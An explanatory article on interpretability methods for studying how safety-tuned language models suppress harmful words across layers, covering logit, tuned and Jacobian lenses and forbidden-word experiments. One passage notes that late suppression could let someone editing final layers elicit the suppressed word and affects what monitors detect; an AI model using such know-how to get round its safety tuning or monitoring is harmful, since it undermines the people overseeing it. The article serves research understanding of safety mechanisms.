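# How safety-tuned language models replace harmful words, layer by layer

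## What it means for a model to replace a word it will not say

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program running it picks one of the likely ones. Developers usually train a model first on a huge body of text, to improve its predictions, and then on selected examples, to make harmful text less likely. This second stage, safety tuning, often changes single words. The tuned model produces a milder word or the start of an apology where the earlier version would have produced an insult or the first step of a dangerous recipe. Models compute their predictions in a fixed sequence of layers, so researchers can look for the layer at which the replacement becomes more likely than the original.

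In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) gave the prompt "Holy" to GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer OpenAI model, before and after training it to avoid toxic language. The original model's five most likely next tokens were, in order, "shit", "crap", "cow", "hell" and "fuck". The tuned model's were "cow", "crap", "Grail", "shit" and "smokes". The original model swore and the tuned model said "cow", but both then made an enthusiastic remark about a book.

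After tuning, the swear word fell from first place on the list to fourth. The original model already ranked "cow" third. Both lists show only the end of the computation, not what happened in the 24 layers before it.

### How a transformer arrives at its next token

GPT-2 is a transformer, the standard design for large language models. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe a column of 12 to 96 or more stacked blocks, or layers, above each input token. An embedding matrix first turns the token into a vector, which is a list of 1,024 numbers in GPT-2 medium. Each layer then adds something to the vector as it passes up the column. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

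Each layer adds to the residual stream twice. First, attention compares the current position with the earlier ones, weights each by how well it matches, and adds a weighted sum of information from those positions. Attention is the only part of the network that carries information between positions, so an instruction at the start of a prompt can affect a word at the end only through it. Then a feed-forward network, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time and makes the second addition. In GPT-2 medium, each MLP has 4,096 neurons. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the residual stream and adds a fixed vector, called its value vector, scaled by the strength of its response.

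In symbols, *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update at layer ℓ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MLP}}$$

where *h* is the residual stream at one position. After the last layer, *L*, the model rescales the vector, a step called layer normalization (LN), and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix *W*<sub>U</sub>, which has one row per vocabulary token. The product is one score for each token, its logit. A function called softmax then exponentiates the logits and divides each by their total, which yields probabilities that sum to one:

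$$p(\text{next token}) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L)\big)$$

Softmax makes it easy to compare two words, because the ratio of their probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, *z*:

$$\frac{p(\text{harmful})}{p(\text{substitute})} = e^{\,z_{\text{harmful}} - z_{\text{substitute}}}$$

The logit gap is the harmful word's logit minus the substitute's, and e raised to that gap is the ratio of their probabilities. At a gap of zero the two words are equally likely, at 1 the harmful word is about 2.7 times as likely, and below zero the substitute is more likely. One word's logit is much less informative by itself, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

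Because the components all work by addition and the unembedding is linear, a word's final logit can be written as a sum. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) give one term for the original embedding, one for each MLP and one for each attention head (each layer runs several heads in parallel). The split is exact only if the scale factor in the final normalization, which depends on the whole vector, is held fixed. The terms can be positive or negative. An active neuron raises a token's logit if its value vector points along that token's row of the unembedding matrix, and lowers it if the vector points against the row. A layer therefore cannot delete what earlier layers wrote, but it can cancel it, so a word's logit may rise over many layers and lose all of that gain in one.

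### What pretraining and safety tuning each do

Pretraining, the first and much larger round of training, trains a model only to predict the next token of existing text, and plenty of that text is abusive, false or dangerous. Jurafsky and Martin attribute the harmfulness of untuned models partly to the mismatch between this objective and what people need from a model. They cite 2020 work by Gehman and colleagues in which entirely non-toxic prompts could lead large models to produce hate speech and abuse. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. If it ranks "shit" as the most likely word after "Holy", that is probably just an accurate prediction by the standard of pretraining.

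Safety tuning continues the training on different text. One method, supervised fine-tuning, keeps the next-token objective. Developers collect harmful questions, such as how to embezzle money, pair them with answers that begin with words like "I can't fulfill that request", and train the model to predict the answers.

Another method works from preferences. People, or an automatic procedure, mark one of two continuations as the better, and training then raises its probability relative to the other's. Lee and colleagues used a variant called direct preference optimization (DPO), whose loss for a single pair of continuations is

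$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-)}\right)$$

Here *y*<sub>+</sub> is the preferred continuation and *y*<sub>−</sub> the rejected one, π is a continuation's probability under the model in training, and π<sub>ref</sub> is its probability under a frozen copy of the original model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that scales the comparison. The loss falls as the ratio of the preferred continuation's probability to the rejected one's rises relative to its value under the original model.

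Every quantity in that formula comes from the model's output, so the formula does not specify which layers should change. The loss would fall if one large change in the last layer pushed "shit" below "cow", or if many small changes in earlier layers kept "shit" from ever ranking above "cow". Supervised fine-tuning also allows either kind of change. Only experiments can show which happens in a given model. They are practical because this kind of tuning does not alter the architecture, so each layer of the tuned model has an exact counterpart in the base model.

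### Three kinds of substitution

Studies of word replacement measure several different events, and it is easy to run them together.

In the "Holy" example, a milder word replaces the swear word. Both words fit grammatically at the same position, so the logit gap between them has a clear meaning. The experimenter compares two models on one prompt.

A refusal replaces a whole answer. Chat models receive the user's request inside a template that ends with a marker for the assistant's turn, and the reply starts right after that marker. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) notes that refusals often contain set phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and counts any reply with such a phrase as a refusal. When a reply opens with "I'm", that word usually displaces an ordinary opening such as "Sure" or "Here". Any dangerous words would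 come many tokens later. A reading at the first position can therefore show the opening of a refusal becoming more likely relative to the opening of an answer, but it can't show what happens to a particular harmful word. The phrases are also weak evidence about the rest of the reply, which is why Arditi and colleagues had a separate classifier judge whether the content was harmful.

A model can also avoid a word because the prompt forbids it. *Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and Hariharan, 2023) studies this case in Llama-2, using prompts such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" with an instruction not to say "California". The expected word is true and harmless, so the instruction is the only reason to avoid it. The experiment is clean because there is one known correct answer and the same model can be run with and without the prohibition. It is a less direct guide to safety tuning,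 which stores its preferences in the weights, because here the prohibition is in the prompt and attention has to carry it to the position of the answer. The two might use the same mechanism, but we cannot assume that they do.

### Full refusals and partial safe answers

Since 2025 the line between answering and refusing has become less sharp. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI had traditionally trained its models either to comply in full or to refuse outright, depending on the request's apparent intent. Their example is a question about the electrical set-up for igniting a small pyrotechnic charge remotely. OpenAI's o3, trained this way, answered with figures when the question read like an engineering exercise, but gave a one-line apology in response to a blunter request for the same information.

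Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the reply instead of the request. A supervised stage teaches the model to select among a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that stays general and leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that points to permissible alternatives. A stage of reinforcement learning follows, in which the model generates replies and receives a reward for each:

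$$r = h \times s$$

Both factors run from 0 to 1. The safety score *s* is 1 for a reply that complies with the policy and 0 for a severe violation, so the product is 0 for a severe violation, however useful the reply might be. The helpfulness score *h* can be high for a direct answer or for good alternatives to one. The product is low for a bare refusal because the reply is safe but not very helpful.

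GPT-5's reply to the engineering version of the question began "Sorry—I can't help with detailed, actionable instructions". It then referred the user to professional fireworks standards and offered a checklist for vendors and a circuit template without numbers. Such a reply ranks above a hard refusal on the helpfulness scale that Yuan and colleagues used. A hard refusal scores 1 out of 4, while a reply that meets part of the request, or gives concrete alternatives that advance the user's goal, scores 3.

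GPT-5's first words closely resemble those of a hard refusal, so a method that looks only at the first token or two would class the two replies together. The safe completion also leaves out the currents and resistances without putting a substitute for them at any one position, so a layer-by-layer analysis of such an answer may have no pair of words to compare.

### Late suppression and early diversion

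When a harmful word and a substitute compete for the same position, we can ask how the logit gap between them changes from layer to layer. The logit lens approximates the gap at a middle layer by applying the model's final normalization and unembedding to the residual stream there. Plotted against layer, the base model's gap ends above zero and the tuned model's ends below. The tuned model's curve could end below zero in two different ways.

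In late suppression, the harmful word gains in the middle layers, much as it does in the base model, and loses in the last ones. The tuned curve climbs with the base curve and then drops through zero near the right-hand edge. In early diversion, the harmful word never gains as much as it did in the base model. The two curves separate early, and the tuned one stays low, with no late plunge because there is little height to lose. Some invented gaps for a 24-layer model show the contrast:

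| After layer | Base model | Tuned model, late suppression | Tuned model, early diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 18 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 24 | 5 | −1 | −1 |

Both tuned models end with the substitute about 2.7 times as likely as the harmful word, so these odds don't distinguish them, but their internal differences could matter for safety. Under late suppression, the harmful word is the stronger candidate through most of the network. A monitor might detect it there, and someone able to edit the last layers might get the model to output it. Under early diversion, a monitor has less to detect in the middle layers, although weights that could promote the word may still be present but inactive.

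The patterns also require different evidence. You can see a hump followed by a fall in the tuned model's curve alone, but a low, flat curve is hard to interpret without the base model's curve, since the word may never have been a strong candidate at that prompt. For words forbidden by instruction, the comparison is the run without the prohibition.

The gap can also fall either because the harmful word is losing or because the substitute is gaining, and only the first is suppression in the strict sense. Telling them apart requires a separate curve for each word. Even then, the result may not fit either description neatly. A harmful word can gain less than it did in the base model and still decline at the end, which would appear as a lower hump followed by a smaller fall.

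## How to read a model's next-word guess at each layer, 2020 to 2026

Plotting the logit gap against layer requires logits at every layer, but a transformer computes them only after the last one. Researchers fill in the missing values with tools called lenses. *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) loosely defines a lens as anything that turns a model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output) into something a person can partly interpret, usually a probability for each token. The logit lens dates from 2020, the tuned lens from 2023 and the Jacobian lens from July 2026. Each replaces the layers after the chosen one with something simpler, and the choice of replacement can change the shape of the plot.

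### The logit lens

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, took the simplest course and left the later layers out altogether. To read layer ℓ, you run the model on a prompt as usual and save the residual stream at the position just before the word of interest. You then apply the model's own final normalization to the saved vector, multiply the result by the unembedding matrix, and convert the scores with softmax:

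$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\,\operatorname{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

At the last layer this is the model's real output, so a logit-lens curve always ends at the true value. Everywhere else it is an approximation. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, spell out what the approximation ignores. The model's actual logits depend on the residual stream at layer ℓ plus everything that the later layers add to it,

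$$W_U\,\operatorname{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} \Delta_k\Big)$$

and the logit lens sets the sum to zero. A reading after layer 12 of GPT-2 medium is therefore the prediction the model would make if its last 12 layers added nothing.

nostalgebraist tried this on the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, using a passage from the abstract of the paper on its successor, GPT-3. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Then came shallow guesses, often words of the right part of speech or register, and then better ones. After "GPT-3, an", the early guesses included "enormous" and "massive". After "aut", one was "oreceptor", which later gave way to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the guess "million" gave way to a comma, though the correct word was "billion".

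The top guess is only the highest of some 50,000 scores, so nostalgebraist also plotted how the token that ended up first ranked at each layer. It was usually already near the top by the middle of the network. One exception came when the text repeated an earlier sentence about the word "plasma". The model correctly predicted "plasma" in its final output, but the word ranked poorly until the last layers. So a word can evidently jump in rank late in the network for reasons unrelated to safety.

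It is a little surprising that the logit lens works, because a model could do the same computation as GPT-2 while rotating its vectors by some arbitrary angle at each layer. No information would be lost, but the unembedding matrix would produce gibberish everywhere except at the end. nostalgebraist gives two reasons why real models tend not to do this. Each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it, so the easiest thing for a layer to learn is to leave the coordinates alone. Training also usually penalizes large weights, which favours many small changes over one big one. Neither reason guarantees that a model will keep the same coordinates throughout, and nostalgebraist warned from the start that the lens shows only some of what the activations contain.

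### An ordinary prediction, layer by layer

Suppression is easier to recognize after seeing a reading without it. *Decoding intermediate activations in llama-2-7b* (2023) provides one by applying the logit lens to a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, with layers numbered 0 to 31, on the prompt "The capital of Germany is".

The first layer mostly predicts what most often follows "is", and its top token is "nt", from "isn't". Around layer 11, the readings include words for "city" in other languages, and relevant English words appear by layer 14. "Capital" and "Germany" first combine into "Berlin" at layer 19. Between layers 20 and 24, the probability of "Berlin" rises from under 1% to 96%.

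The probability of "Berlin" falls again from layer 24 to layer 31, while other words that could continue a sentence about the capital of Germany gain, such as "a", "the", "home" and "located". Nobody trained the model to avoid "Berlin", but if the word had been an insult, this curve could easily have been mistaken for late suppression, because a strong candidate in the later middle layers loses probability just before the output. A late fall in one word's probability is therefore weak evidence of suppression without a comparison run in which nothing discourages the word.

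The same post also decodes what attention alone adds at a given layer, before it joins the residual stream. At layer 24, these additions consistently favoured words related to countries, even where no country was a likely continuation. For example, "Pineapples are a delicious fruit" produced tokens associated with Hawaii, but the model continued by saying that pineapples can be eaten fresh or used in cooking. A harmful word could therefore rank first for a single component without being a likely output, so readings of the whole residual stream better show which words the model might output.

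### Why early layers read badly

The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 and much worse on some other models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model similar in design to GPT-2, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions before layer 21 for their example text. The lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M.

Logit-lens readings are biased even where they look sensible. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probability for each vocabulary item over a large body of text and compared the result with the same average for the model's real output. With an unbiased lens, the two averages would match even if single predictions differed. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, they were 4 to 5 bits apart at most layers on a standard measure of the distance between distributions. On the same measure, the final outputs of two Pythia models, one about 75 times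 the size of the other, differ by only 0.0068 bits. The logit lens may therefore give a swear word a probability that is far too low, or too high, at layer 10 on every prompt.

This mismatch has at least three causes. Later layers add a nonzero average, so leaving them out removes a constant that the final normalization and unembedding rely on. A few dimensions of the residual stream take very large values at only some layers, and these can outweigh the rest. The representation as a whole also drifts, so the same feature may lie along somewhat different directions at layers 5 and 25. The mismatch is worse at layers further from the end.

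### The tuned lens

The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer. It multiplies the vector by a matrix *A*<sub>ℓ</sub> and adds a constant vector *b*<sub>ℓ</sub> before the usual final steps:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The constant approximates the average contribution of the skipped layers, and the matrix converts one layer's coordinates into those of the last. Belrose and colleagues start with a matrix that leaves its input unchanged. They then train the matrix and the constant, keeping the model frozen, so that the lens's output distribution matches the model's final one as closely as possible. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, far less than pretraining uses.

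The corrected readings are much less biased and predict text better at every layer. Belrose and colleagues also identified the directions that most influenced the lens and removed them from the model's activations. This had a disproportionate effect on the model's output too, which suggests that the lens relies on features the model uses.

Their most useful result for studies of safety tuning concerns LLaMA 13B and Vicuna 13B, a chat model that other developers made by fine-tuning LLaMA. A lens trained only on LLaMA worked about as well on Vicuna as one trained on Vicuna itself. The two lenses did not differ significantly on conversations about helpfulness and harm, and the LLaMA lens was worse by at most 0.3 bits per byte on general text. Fine-tuning apparently changed the coordinates very little, so the same lens can be used on a base model and its tuned version. Vicuna is only one case,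 though, and heavier safety training might change the coordinates more.

### The Jacobian lens

The tuned lens learns from examples of what the model eventually outputs. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) describes a lens that learns from small disturbances instead.

Suppose you change one number in the residual stream at a middle layer by a tiny amount and let the remaining layers run. Every number in the final vector will shift a little, both at that position and at later ones. A table of all these sensitivities is called a Jacobian. For GPT-2 medium it would have 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns. One such table describes one prompt, so the method averages over about a thousand prompts, over every starting position *t* and over every position *t*′ from there on:

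$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The reading then multiplies the saved vector by this average before the usual steps:

$$\text{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\,\operatorname{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If *J* is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. The two lenses agree closely in the last several layers of the models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, mostly Claude Sonnet 4.5. In earlier layers, the Jacobian lens still produces intelligible words where the logit lens often does not. Neither is much use in roughly the first third of the network.

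Because the average includes later positions, a high score means that the vector tends to make the model produce the word now or later. A Hugging Face community article, *J-Space* (2026), gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens gives tentative completions such as "been", "not" and "a", then "spider" and "legs" after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to 24, before "legs" and "claws" replace it. "Spiders" would be ungrammatical as the next word, but working out the answer requires the concept. The Jacobian lens is better at finding such concepts that are not the next word.

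That strength makes substitution harder to study. If a user asks about a poison and the model refuses, a high score for the poison's name in the middle layers may only mean that the model has represented the topic of the question, which even a well-behaved model must do to refuse. The score isn't evidence that the name was competing to be the next token. The readings do switch to the next token in the last few layers, but the logit lens works nearly as well there.

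Gurnee and colleagues checked the lens against the model's behaviour by telling Claude to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the answer, the order of the candidates in the lens reading closely matched their order in the output, and the match improved in later layers. They then swapped the component for the chosen item with the component for another, such as "soccer" with "rugby". The new item entered the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials. The directions the lens finds therefore affect what the model produces, at least for words it is about to report.

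### How a correction can import the work of later layers

Unlike the plain logit lens, the tuned lens has a trained correction, which can make it "skip ahead" to the final output. Gurnee and colleagues found this tendency on prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), written by an outside researcher at Anthropic's request, explains that a lens fitted to final outputs learns what usually accompanies a given activation by the end of the network, including concepts that only later layers compute. The Jacobian instead measures the effect of a change too small to trigger most of that later processing.

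A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter for a harmful word. Let *h* be the strength of the word's direction at a middle layer. In 99 of 100 contexts, *h* is 0, and the later layers would pass on any small change in it unaltered. In the other context, *h* is 3, and the later layers subtract twice its value, leaving −3.

The logit lens gives the correct value at the middle layer, 3. A straight-line fit from middle values to final values is determined by the only informative case, in which 3 becomes −3. The fit therefore multiplies by −1 and gives −3 at a layer where no suppression has happened yet. The Jacobian lens averages the local slopes, of which 99 are +1 and one is −1. The average slope is 0.98, so this lens gives 2.94, which is nearly correct.

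A lens fitted to a safety-tuned model's own outputs could make it look as if the early layers had already turned to another word, when in fact later layers suppressed the harmful one. Training the lens on the base model and then applying it to the tuned model should avoid most of this problem, because the base model's later layers never learned to suppress the word. But they may have learned to promote it. If so, the lens would overstate how strongly the early layers favor the harmful word.

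Suppression by later layers can distort the Jacobian lens's reading too. The reading in the example was nearly right only because suppression was rare. If the later layers had opposed the word in every context, the average slope would have been −1 too. Gurnee and colleagues average over text resembling pretraining data, where refusals are presumably uncommon, but a behavior that safety tuning had made general could still affect *J*.

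### How well the newer lenses have held up

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* uses Qwen 3.6 27B, an open Chinese model, to repeat much of the original work, with 25 prompts instead of a thousand. The outside reviewer found the central claims persuasive. Swapping one item for another had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and telling the model to keep a concept in mind had a moderate effect on the readings. Tests involving several languages and misspelled words replicated well. Tests of rhyme planning and multi-step arithmetic failed, which the reviewer thought might have been due to experimenter error or a weaker model. In questions requiring two steps of factual recall, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate fact, so that test could not show much about intermediates.

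According to the review, versions of the Jacobian lens that consider only the current position beat the logit lens by a small margin in Anthropic's quantitative tests. Most of the advantage came from including later positions, so the method is less useful for judging which of two words is more likely to come next than for finding hidden reasoning. The reviewer also expects many false positives and recommends the lens more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

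The Jacobian lens did worse than its predecessor on GPT-2. An independent test used 60 prompts to compare how highly each lens ranked the model's final top token. The Jacobian lens ranked it lower at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, and at the remaining layer it was ahead only by a rank of 220 to 221. It was also worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, which should be its strength. Fitting it on 150 text sequences instead of 30 made no real difference.

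This was a small project by a self-described beginner, but the code passed two sensible checks, one of which confirmed that setting *J* to the identity matrix reproduces the logit lens exactly. The result does not contradict the findings on Claude and Qwen, which are far larger models. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether small models have the structure their lens detects, and the logit lens has always worked best on GPT-2. The logit lens therefore looks like the safer choice for the "Holy" experiment, which used GPT-2 medium.

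Ayonrinde and Lindsey (October 2026) reported in *Circuits Updates* that some text positions contribute very noisy values that corrupt the method's average. Their J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each, and learns weights that mostly discard the clusters with poor readings. Like the original lens, it produces one matrix per layer. In tests they describe as preliminary, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original did.

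A different kind of tool translates activations into whole sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model to describe an activation in text and a second to reconstruct the activation from that description. The better the reconstruction, the more of the activation the text must have captured, although training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions. A description can convey ideas that no single token expresses, but it doesn't give a score for each possible next word, so it can't be plotted as a logit gap.

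In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December), Lindsey (2026) attributes Anthropic's interest in methods that read activations directly partly to changes in its models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so less of that reasoning can be checked in the text. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy such methods.

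### Layers are not moments of deliberation

The next-word guess at a middle layer comes from the researcher's analysis, which converts the layer's vector into a list of words. The model never does this conversion at a middle layer. Its later layers work on the vector itself, most of which may have nothing to do with either the swear word or the polite alternative. A lens plot therefore doesn't show that the model first thought of the swear word, then reconsidered and settled on something polite, though the phrase "next-word guess" encourages that reading.

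Belrose and colleagues object on more technical grounds to treating logit-lens readings as beliefs that the model revises. A rational agent's beliefs should not move in a predictable direction, because the agent should already have taken the predictable part into account. Logit-lens readings do move predictably, since the lens assigns too little probability to certain words at a given layer on almost every prompt. Part of the apparent revision is therefore this bias shrinking in later layers.

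Layers run in order, so a model can carry out a few dependent steps within one pass. But the number of steps is fixed, and no layer can send results back to an earlier one. To compute for longer, the model has to write tokens and read them back at later positions. When a reasoning model drafts several sentences about whether to answer a request, that is much closer to deliberation than anything that happens between layers 18 and 24 for a single token. "Late" in a lens plot means close to the output, and a late change is not evidence that the model hesitated.

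### From readings to a measure of substitution

Once there are logits for a harmful word and its substitute at each layer, several measures are possible, and they can disagree. The numbers below are invented:

| Layer | Harmful word's logit | Substitute's logit | Logit gap | Harmful word's two-word probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2 | 1 | +1 | 0.73 |
| Middle | 5 | 3 | +2 | 0.88 |
| Last | 4 | 6 | −2 | 0.12 |

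The last column gives the harmful word's share of the probability if only these two words were available. It depends on the gap *g* alone:

$$p_{\text{two-word}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

The harmful word scores higher than the substitute at the first two layers and lower at the last, so the crossover lies between the middle layer and the last. The gap falls by 4 between those layers. A drop in the harmful word's score appears to account for 1 of this and a rise in the substitute's score for 3, which would make it mainly a case of promotion.

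That split is less reliable than it looks, because a logit is meaningful only relative to other logits. Suppose the average logit over the whole vocabulary also rose by 3 between the middle layer and the last. Relative to that average, the substitute did not change and the harmful word fell by 4. Anyone plotting a separate curve for each word should therefore first subtract the vocabulary average at each layer, and report doing so. This subtraction does not change the gap between the two words.

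**Probability.** A word's ordinary probability depends on every other word in the vocabulary, so it can fall even when nothing acts against that word in particular. If a third word with a logit of 0 is added to the middle layer in the table, the harmful word has a probability of about 0.88 and the substitute 0.12. If the third word's logit then rises to 8 while the other two stay the same, the harmful word drops to about 0.05 and the substitute to 0.006, but the gap is still +2 and the two-word probability is still 0.88. The late decline of "Berlin" probably happened at least partly for this reason, since several other continuations gained at once.

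The third word might be the real substitute. If a tuned model ends up with "goodness" while the experimenter is tracking "cow", the gap between the swear word and "cow" won't show the replacement. Experimenters should therefore look at the full list of top tokens before choosing a pair.

**Rank** is easy to understand and comparable across models, but it doesn't show how far apart the words' scores are. A word can fall from first place to fourth because three others narrowly overtook it, or because its logit dropped by 10. Rank can also make a bad lens look good. In the GPT-2 test, a version of the Jacobian lens that kept only its largest entries beat the logit lens on rank at 7 of 11 layers, because it favoured commas, spaces and other common tokens on every prompt, and these are often right.

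**The size of the gap** can shrink towards zero even if no layer has written anything against the harmful word. The final normalization rescales each layer's vector to a standard length before the unembedding, so if later layers add a lot of unrelated content, the part that separates the two words becomes a smaller share of the vector. Rescaling cannot reverse the gap's sign, though a fixed offset that some models' normalization adds can. A crossover is therefore stronger evidence than a decline that later layers acted against the harmful word.

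Harmful meanings rarely depend on one token. "Shit" has near-synonyms, and most vocabularies contain separate tokens for a word with and without a capital letter or a space in front. Refusals can open with "I", "Sorry" or "As". For a set *H* of harmful tokens and a set *S* of substitutes, the natural extension of the gap is

$$G = \log \sum_{i \in H} e^{z_i} - \log \sum_{j \in S} e^{z_j}$$

which is the logarithm of the ratio between the two sets' total probabilities. With two harmful tokens at logit 4 and a single substitute at 4.5, each separate gap is −0.5 and the substitute seems to be ahead. The combined gap is about +0.19, because the model is more likely to produce one or other of the harmful tokens. The sets should be fixed before anyone looks at the results, since a flexible choice of words can produce almost any curve.

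A word that the vocabulary splits into several tokens is harder to handle. The lens can read only the first piece at the position where the word would begin, and many innocent words may share that piece. "Aut", in nostalgebraist's example, could have led to "autoreceptor" or "autoregressive". The final probability of a whole word is a product,

$$p(\text{word}) = p(\text{piece}_1) \times p(\text{piece}_2 \mid \text{piece}_1) \times \dots$$

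and each factor after the first requires another run with the earlier pieces already in place. In those runs the model has been forced to start the word, so their middle layers reveal little about whether it would have done so. Most experimenters would do better to choose words that are single tokens, at the cost of leaving out many chemical names and other technical terms. The Jacobian lens has the same limitation in its basic form, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge.

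**Paired runs** deal with several of these problems together. Feed the same text to the base model and the tuned one, read both with the same lens at the same position, and subtract:

$$D_\ell = g_\ell^{\text{tuned}} - g_\ell^{\text{base}}$$

If the lens overrates the harmful word by a fixed amount at some layer, the error appears in both terms and cancels, provided that tuning has barely changed the coordinates. For the invented 24-layer models in the earlier table of curves, the differences after layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 are 0, 0, 0 and −6 with late suppression, and −0.3, −1.6, −4 and −6 with early diversion. The first clear departure from zero marks the earliest layer at which tuning visibly affects this pair of words. To learn which components produce that difference, researchers need interventions such as activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into another.

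The two runs are comparable only where all the text before the reading is the same. Once one model has written "cow" and the other a swear word, later readings follow different text. Averages over many prompts can also mislead. If half the prompts show late suppression and half show early diversion, the mean curve has a modest hump and a modest fall, a shape that may not occur on any single prompt. Plotting some individual curves next to the average takes little effort and helps catch this.

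Testing an instruction that forbids a word requires running the same model on two prompts that can't be identical. A control prompt of the same form that forbids an irrelevant word, and mentions the expected answer elsewhere without forbidding it, is a closer match than a prompt with no prohibition. Removing the prohibition also removes the mention of the word, and Gurnee and colleagues found that mentioning a concept can by itself raise its reading.

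## Forbidding a word by instruction: experiments from 2023 to 2026

The experiments on words forbidden by instruction began in December 2023, when Wang and colleagues gave Meta's Llama-2-chat prompts about the Golden Gate Bridge.

### Forbidden facts in Llama-2

Besides banning a word, the instructions told the model to answer truthfully with a single word. Wang and colleagues ran each unfinished sentence in three versions that differed only in the forbidden word: the correct answer ("California"), a wrong answer of the same type ("Florida") or an unrelated word ("floor").

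Forbidding the correct answer cut its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, compared with forbidding a wrong one. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 1,000-fold fall takes a probability of 90% to about 0.9%. The dataset favoured large effects because Wang and colleagues kept only facts that the model got right more than half the time under both of the other bans, and for which forbidding the correct answer cut its odds at least 100-fold. The average therefore covers only bans that worked, and can't be used to estimate how often Llama-2 obeys one.

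The model usually replaced the forbidden word with the next-highest-ranked candidate that wasn't a variant of it. If the top four candidates were "Football", "Futbol", "FOOT" and "Tennis" when the prompt banned an unrelated word, forbidding "Football" reliably produced "Tennis". We would expect this if something lowered the ranking of the correct answer and its close variants but kept the other candidates in the same order.

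To find out what did the pushing, Wang and colleagues used the fact that the final residual stream is a sum. In the 7-billion-parameter model it has 1,057 terms: the initial embedding, 32 MLPs and 1,024 attention heads. They took a run with a harmless ban, swapped in one component's output from the run that forbade the correct answer, and recalculated the correct answer's log-odds (LO). The importance of component *i* is the average change,

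$$I_i = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{LO}\Big(r_i^{\text{ban}} + \sum_{j \neq i} r_j^{\text{control}}\Big) - \mathrm{LO}\Big(\sum_j r_j^{\text{control}}\Big)\Big]$$

where *r* is what a component adds at the last position. They then swapped in components cumulatively, starting with the most suppressive. The first 35, of which 28 were attention heads and 7 were MLPs, reduced the odds as much as swapping all 1,057. The effects of the remaining 1,022 therefore roughly cancel out, and some of them favour the forbidden answer. The 13-billion and 70-billion versions of the model needed 36 and 34 components, although they have many more to choose from.

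No single component accounts for most of the reduction in the odds. The most important one, head 9 in layer 18, cuts them by a factor of only about 2.3 by itself.

In the smallest model, the six top-ranked heads that Wang and colleagues examined most closely are in layers 18 to 27, with layers numbered 0 to 31. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the corresponding heads are all in the last eight of 40 layers. This suggests that suppression happens late, but the method favours late layers because it counts only what a component writes directly into the final sum. It misses early heads that help a later head attend to the forbidden word. Head 9 in layer 18, for example, attended strongly to the forbidden word only after earlier layers had added information at both positions, so more components help to compute the suppression than the 35 that write it into the final sum.

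### How a head lowers the score of a word it attends to

An attention head can make a model less likely to produce a word by attending to an earlier occurrence of it. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) worked out how one head does this in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. Given the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head, in the second-to-last layer, then attends back to "love" and writes a vector that lowers that word's score, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

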